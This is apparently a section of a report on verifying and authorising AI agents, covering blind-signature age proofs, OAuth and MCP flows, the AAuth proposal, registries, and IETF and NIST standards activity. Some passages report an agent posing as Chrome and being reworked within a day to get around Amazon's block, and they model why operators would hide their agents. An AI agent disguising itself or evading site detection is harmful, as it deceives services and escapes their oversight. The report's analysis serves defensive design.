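To prove a single attribute, an issuer can sign a token without seeing it, by a method called a *blind signature*. In the version based on RSA, a widely used type of public-key cryptography, the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private key *d*, and all the arithmetic is modulo *N*:

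1. The user's device derives a token *t* from a random number and hides it by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is another random number. It sends *t* × *r*ᵉ to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that she is over 18 and raises the number to the power *d*. Because (*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *r*, the result is *t*ᵈ × *r*.
3. Her device divides by *r* and keeps *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen.
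4. The supplier raises *t*ᵈ to the power *e*, gets *t* back and accepts the proof. It records *t* so that nobody can use the token twice.

The issuer and the supplier can't use this arithmetic to connect the token with the age check, even if they compare their records. They could still make a good guess if only one person obtained a token that morning. The drawback of this privacy is that nobody can trace a token that its holder gives to a thief.

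Cloudflare has moved towards this kind of proof, and holds that sites should let visitors prove "behavior without proving identity" (PC Gamer, *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*). The company argues that a person booking concert tickets and an assistant booking them for her both need anonymity.

When an agent orders paper, identifying itself gives up little anonymity, because the supplier needs a delivery address and payment anyway. The loss matters much more when an agent reads about an illness or a political party, where the site isn't charging anyone and has little reason to know who is asking. A rule could therefore let agents read public pages without identifying themselves and require the operator's name when they place an order.

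### Agents that don't declare themselves

All of this assumes the agent cooperates. An agent that uses the office manager's own browser sends the supplier her cookies from her usual computer. Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer, and advises treating a valid session as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not as proof that a person acted.

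Services can sometimes detect software that doesn't identify itself. Corral and colleagues report that Cloudflare's system classified all the undeclared crawling they observed as automated, and that none of it passed the challenges sites use to check that a visitor is human. But they could count only traffic they had already recognised, so their result doesn't show what share of all undeclared crawling the system detects. They also give no figure for people wrongly blocked. Crawling tens of thousands of sites from changing addresses is also much easier to notice than an agent making one purchase from an office computer.

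According to Kaba, Amazon detected and blocked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025, although the agent presented itself as Chrome. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. This account comes from one party to a lawsuit, but it suggests that a site can detect an undeclared agent in a user's browser, though it may not be able to do so for long.

Cloudflare now also assesses visitors continuously, partly by how they move the cursor. Agent developers can try to imitate those movements, and someone who controls her computer by voice may be mistaken for software. Even perfect detection would show only that a program was clicking. Loosemore points out that it can't establish whether the customer told the program to do so.

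A rule that only honest operators follow can still be useful, depending on what happens to the agents that follow it. Write *q* for the chance that a site detects an undeclared agent, *H* for what an undetected visit is worth to the operator, *F* for what it loses if caught and *D* for what a declared visit is worth. Hiding pays when

(1 − *q*) × *H* − *q* × *F* > *D*

Suppose *H* is $10 and *F* is $20. If the site blocks every declared agent, *D* is zero and hiding pays unless the site catches more than a third of undeclared agents. If the site serves declared agents nearly as well as people, so that *D* is $8, hiding pays only if the site catches fewer than about 7% of undeclared agents. These numbers are invented, but a site that asks agents to identify themselves so it can block them clearly gives their operators a reason to lie.

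The rule also works better on some operators than on others. A large company has a reputation to protect and can be sued, so *F* is high. *F* is low for a thief with a stolen login, because he is already hiding from worse punishment. Once honest agents start declaring themselves, a larger share of the undeclared agents will therefore be those the supplier most wants to keep out. A missing label does not show that a person is present.

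A site's terms of service can require agents to identify themselves, but the terms may bind only the site's users and not the agent's developer. PPC Land reports that Amazon acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its own users, not the browser maker Perplexity. Users can't add an identifying label that the browser doesn't provide, so Amazon would have to penalize them for Perplexity's choice or persuade Perplexity to cooperate.

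A label would also not reduce every burden that AI places on services. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The published cases of this kind involve people and their representatives using AI to write, not agents acting alone. If a homeowner submits an AI-written objection herself, there is no agent on the site to label, and the municipality still has to answer the objection.

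The practical course for the paper supplier is to give agents a reason to declare themselves, but not to rely on their doing so. It can offer invoices and higher limits to agents whose operators it can verify, let anyone read its prices, and require the same confirmation for a year-long contract whether the customer seems to be a person or a program.

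## Extending OAuth or building new protocols

An operator willing to identify its agent to a supplier it may never have dealt with still needs a protocol that the supplier's software supports. Engineers disagree about whether to assemble that protocol from OAuth and other existing standards, design a new one for agents, or add a layer or registry on top of the existing standards. The choice affects who has to change their software and how much a supplier can learn about an unfamiliar agent.

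### Building on OAuth

Kasselman and colleagues' draft combines workload identifiers, short-lived keys and OAuth tokens, and introduces as little new technology as possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports this approach in *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, arguing that most of the security problems with today's agents are decades old. People hand agents their own passwords, leave long-lived API keys in configuration files and grant far more access than a job needs. Existing standards offer remedies for all three problems, so a firm could start fixing them without waiting for a new protocol.

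MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, also relies on OAuth. Suppose the paper supplier offers its ordering API through an MCP server. Under the November 2025 version of MCP's specification, an agent connecting for the first time would go through these steps:

1. The agent calls the server without a token. The server refuses and points to a file that names its authorisation server.
2. The agent reads the authorisation server's published description, which lists the addresses and features it needs.
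3. The agent identifies itself, preferably with a web address where its developer publishes its name and other details. Some servers instead let it register automatically and give it an identifier.
4. The office manager logs in through her browser and approves the access.
5. The agent requests a token for this MCP server in particular. The server must reject tokens meant for other services, and must not pass the agent's token on to another API.

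The rule in step 5 stops one service from reusing the agent's token at another. But authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can skip the procedure. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Some of those servers may offer only public information, so the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

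A supplier that already runs OAuth has little to change. It needs to publish the two descriptions, accept clients it hasn't seen before and check whom each token is for. The office manager uses the login she already has.

The arrangement works less well when the customer and supplier have no existing relationship. The agent can start the connection by itself, but OAuth still assumes a supervising user, so step 4 needs a customer who has an account with the supplier and is available to log in. This causes little trouble with a regular supplier, because one approval can cover many orders. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier overnight, however, has to wait for the customer. OAuth also lets a program get a token under its own identity, without a user, but the supplier then has to decide how far to trust the program alone.

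Extensions can also make OAuth implementations incompatible with each other. NIST mentions separate specifications for structured requests, passing authority along a chain, consulting an outside policy server and tying a token to a key. Two suppliers could both accurately advertise OAuth support but implement different specifications, so an agent written for one might not work with the other.

### AAuth's signed requests

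AAuth, the protocol in which a person server can evaluate requests against a mission, gives each agent its own identity before it contacts any supplier. The purchasing agent's identifier might be `aauth:purchasing@agents.example`. The domain belongs to an *agent provider*, which checks the agent and issues an *agent token* that ties this identifier to the agent's public key. Hardt recommends that these tokens last no more than 24 hours.

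The agent signs every request with the matching private key, so a thief who copies a token can't use it without the key. The signature covers the method, the site, the path and the header that contains the token. It covers the body of an order only if the supplier requires it.

AAuth has five ways for an agent to get access, up from four in earlier versions. They differ in what the supplier learns and who vouches for it:

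| Access mode | What the supplier learns | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent provider |
| Resource-managed | Which customer the agent acts for | The supplier's own login |
| Person identity | Which customer the agent acts for | The customer's person server |
| Person-server authorisation | The customer and the scope she approved | The customer's person server |
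| Federated authorisation | The customer and a decision under the supplier's policy | The supplier's access server |

A supplier can use several modes at once. It might let any identified agent read its prices but require the customer's approval for an order. With person-server authorisation, an order would go like this:

1. The agent reads a file on the supplier's site that describes the API and the kind of token it expects.
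2. The agent asks the firm's person server for a *person token* for this supplier. The token identifies the customer by a pseudonym that differs from supplier to supplier, and it conveys no permission to buy anything.
3. The agent presents the person token and asks to place orders. The supplier returns a *resource token*, a signed statement of the access requested, tied to the agent's key.
4. The agent takes the resource token to the person server, which obtains the office manager's approval if necessary and issues an *auth token*.
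5. The agent signs the order and presents the auth token. The supplier verifies both and applies its own rules.

In federated authorisation, the supplier runs an *access server* that applies its policy. The person server sends the resource token to the access server, which issues the auth token. In resource-managed access, the supplier uses its existing login and then gives the agent a *session token*. This can be an ordinary OAuth token in a wrapper that makes it useless without the agent's signature.

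#### What the supplier can say for itself

In OAuth, the agent describes the access it wants and the ordering API only checks the resulting token. In AAuth, the supplier signs its own description of the operation. The person server must show that description separately from the agent's explanation, and it can't decide on the agent's explanation alone if the supplier has described the same operation. A hijacked agent could call the year-long paper plan a routine restock, but the office manager would also see the supplier's description, which would help her only if it mentioned the other eleven deliveries.

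The supplier can also hold an order while the agent gets approval, then carry it out when the agent returns with an auth token. If the supplier's reply is lost, the agent presents the same token again and the supplier repeats its reply without carrying out the order again. This removes one source of duplicate orders, provided the agent retries as prescribed.

AAuth keeps OAuth's simple scopes, and Hardt leaves more detailed requests to a companion document. The core protocol is therefore no better than OAuth at expressing a limit of $500 a month to the supplier.

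In the three modes that use a person server, the tokens the supplier reads don't contain the agent's identifier. This protects privacy better than Kasselman and colleagues' tokens, which name both the agent and the user. But if a faulty agent product sends every order twice, the supplier can't use the tokens to find the other customers who run it.

### Does this need a new protocol?

Hardt argues that extending OAuth this far would break compatibility and produce something unrecognisable. Some of his complaints apply less to OAuth as engineers now extend it:

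- **Identity.** He says that an OAuth client has a different identifier at every server, and points to MCP's use of automatic registration. But the November 2025 version of MCP prefers a web address, which can stay the same everywhere.
- **Stolen tokens.** Ordinary OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, which anyone who holds them can use. An extension called DPoP ties them to a key, and Hardt himself recommends it for existing OAuth systems.
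- **Missions.** He says that OAuth has no concept of a mission. McGuinness has since proposed one as an extension, though with a different division of responsibility.

The supplier's signed resource token and the customer's own person server are harder to add to OAuth. OAuth's authorisation server belongs to the service the customer wants to use, whereas the customer chooses her person server. An extension could probably imitate both the token and the person server, but suppliers would then have to change about as much as they would for AAuth.

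A new protocol also needs people to run its new parts, such as AAuth's agent providers and person servers. An attacker who stole a person server's signing key could impersonate its customers at every supplier that accepts that server. Hardt lists four implementations of AAuth and calls them all exploratory. The September 2026 draft added the person token and a fifth access mode, and removed the field that named the agent to the supplier. Developers who had built on the previous version would have had to rewrite parts of their software.

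Hardt tries to make adoption easier by letting each party adopt AAuth separately. A supplier that doesn't support it ignores the extra headers, and its usual login still works. Even so, the history of the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP) is discouraging. GNAP, which the IETF published in October 2024, already tied tokens to keys by default and let clients identify themselves without registering first. Hardt objects that GNAP leaves developers dozens of choices before two systems can work together, which may well be true. But nearly two years after GNAP's publication, NIST was still recommending OAuth as a starting point for agents, so a cleaner design is evidently not enough to get people to switch.

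The best argument for AAuth is that it works between organisations with no prior relationship. Any person server can vouch for a customer to any supplier, and neither side has to register with the other first. The supplier can recognise a returning customer but doesn't learn who she is or whether anyone checked her identity. A fraudster can also run a person server, so the supplier still has the usual reasons to ask a new customer for payment in advance.

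Like OAuth, AAuth still relies partly on a supervising user. Hardt recommends that the person server ask for approval the first time an agent needs a person token for a particular supplier. If an agent compares 20 new suppliers that all want to know who the customer is, the office manager, or a program acting for her, would have to answer 20 approval requests.

### Adding a layer or a registry

Sharif wants to keep OAuth and add what it lacks. His framework has five layers, each of which answers a question about an action. For the paper plan they might contain the following:

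| Layer | Question | What it might contain for the paper plan |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is acting? | A signed "passport" for this copy of the agent |
| Authorisation | Is the actor permitted? | The scope of the token and the supplier's rules |
| Attestation | Who says so? | The agent's signed report that paper was running low |
| Evidence | What can others verify independently? | A signed hash of the order, linked to earlier records |
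| Trust | Should the supplier trust the actor in future? | The agent's history and other parties' opinions of it |

An *issuing authority* signs the passport and assigns the agent one of five trust levels, from unsigned to fully audited. The authority could be the firm itself, a commercial service or a public body. Before each operation, the supplier checks the passport and its trust level as well as the usual permissions.

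The division between attestation and evidence is useful. If the agent reports that the cupboard was empty, the supplier has to trust the report, but a hash can show exactly which order the agent sent. Sharif also makes a good case against leaving this to the developers of individual agents, who would choose incompatible signature formats or, in many cases, not add signatures at all. He notes that encrypted web connections became nearly universal only after browsers, cloud companies and certificate authorities made them the default. Agent identity will probably also have to be a default before it becomes nearly universal, whichever protocol is adopted.

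His claim that the five layers are together sufficient is much less convincing. An agent could have a valid passport, an adequate scope, a signed report, an intact record and a spotless history, and still submit the paper plan, which the office manager wouldn't want. The document also defines no messages that a program could send, and other specifications would have to supply the mechanisms it describes. A supplier that doesn't recognise the issuing authority has no more reason to trust the passport than to trust an unfamiliar person server.

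Ramesh Raskar and colleagues focus on finding agents and keeping information about them up to date. In *Upgrade or Switch* (2025), they argue that directories built for websites are too slow for agents that appear, move and disappear within seconds. They compare upgrading the existing systems with replacing them, and expect a mix of both, with central indexes for critical agents and federated networks for more specialised ones.

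The NANDA index, a related proposal, uses a two-step lookup. An agent's name leads to a short index record, which points to a signed document listing the agent's abilities, addresses and credentials. The document holds the details that change often, so the index rarely needs updating.

The argument for switching depends partly on the claim that DNS changes take 24 to 48 hours to spread. That is closer to a bad case than a fixed limit, because domain owners can set cached records to expire after a few minutes. The index would be most useful for finding a supplier's agent, which neither OAuth nor AAuth does.

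Here is how the approaches compare on what each party would have to do:

| | Extended OAuth | AAuth | Added layer or registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Look up servers and manage short-lived tokens | Sign every request and handle several new tokens | Carry a passport or publish an index entry, as well as using OAuth |
| Supplier's software | Publish where its authorisation server is, and add extensions as needed | Verify signatures, and issue resource tokens for the fuller modes | Check passports or consult the index, as well as OAuth |
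| Issuers | Upgrade existing authorisation servers | Set up agent providers and person servers | Set up issuing authorities or index operators |
| What the parties can newly express | Structured limits, and both the agent and the user | The supplier's own signed account of a request | Trust levels, linked evidence and searchable abilities |
| First contact between strangers | Possible, but the customer usually needs an account and a login | Possible without registration, but the customer may be unverified | Useful only if the supplier trusts the issuer or index |

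A firm can combine these approaches. The supplier could keep OAuth for its regular customers, accept AAuth signatures from new agents that read its prices, and appear in an index so that agents can find it. Maintaining all three adds expense, and a small supplier will probably support whatever its shop software includes.

### What standards bodies have agreed on

In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group on agent communication. A co-chair used an AI model to compile the draft record, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which gives the results of eight shows of hands. None of them was binding:

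| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for systems to work together clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
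| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many participants apparently wanted a group but expected it to narrow or rewrite its task, which would explain why the answers on scope and charter look contradictory. The last two rows are less encouraging, given that the IETF recorded 368 attendees and more than three times as many people offered to work on documents as offered to build anything.

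These votes don't show support for replacing OAuth. The organisers proposed a way to keep a conversation's context together across several agents and services, and in their IETF slides they left agent identity to the WIMSE group and authorisation to the OAuth group. Participants disagreed about whether that would work. According to the IETF minutes, Kathleen Moriarty commented that OAuth had been found not to fit, and mentioned the proposals by Hardt and by Kasselman. Suresh Krishnan, one of the presenters, expected the OAuth group to handle agents' permissions. Stephen Farrell wanted to wait until somebody had shown that authorisation information could be passed safely through a chain of agents.

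Participants also asked why communities that already use MCP, or the similar Agent2Agent protocol, would rebuild on a new IETF standard. MCP was still changing, and one participant said that its next version would drop sessions. The session ended without a charter. The area director confirmed that there would be a new mailing list, and the chairs planned to revise the scope there.

Hayes (2026) reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the same week the IETF reviewed the charter for DAWN, a proposed group on finding agents, but didn't adopt it. The article appears to be machine-written, so its explanations deserve some caution, but it names several overlapping proposals, including the Agent Name Service and a Linux Foundation standard called DNS-AID. According to the Internet Society, the IETF had already held a session in March to keep track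 of agent work at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the mobile standards body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation. Agent developers therefore have many specifications to choose from but little assurance about which ones others will implement.

NIST has collected the broadest set of opinions. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. The paper received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the community is divided between supporters of evolutionary and revolutionary standards, and that the evolutionary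 camp is larger.

This is reasonable evidence that most people who build identity systems prefer to extend what they have. However, the paper's question was how to apply existing standards to agents, so it probably attracted more people who thought that was the right question. Many respondents may also sell products based on those standards.

In October NIST published ten design principles based partly on the comments. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record the agent can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. AAuth and extended OAuth could both be designed to meet these principles, but NIST acknowledges that current standards don't yet fully meet all of them.

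The NCCoE plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide. The consumer demonstration will probably be more informative. Inside a company, the same administrators can control the agents, the login system and the services, and NIST says that OAuth and SPIFFE already address much of the problem there. But a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. NIST argues that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is the easy one.
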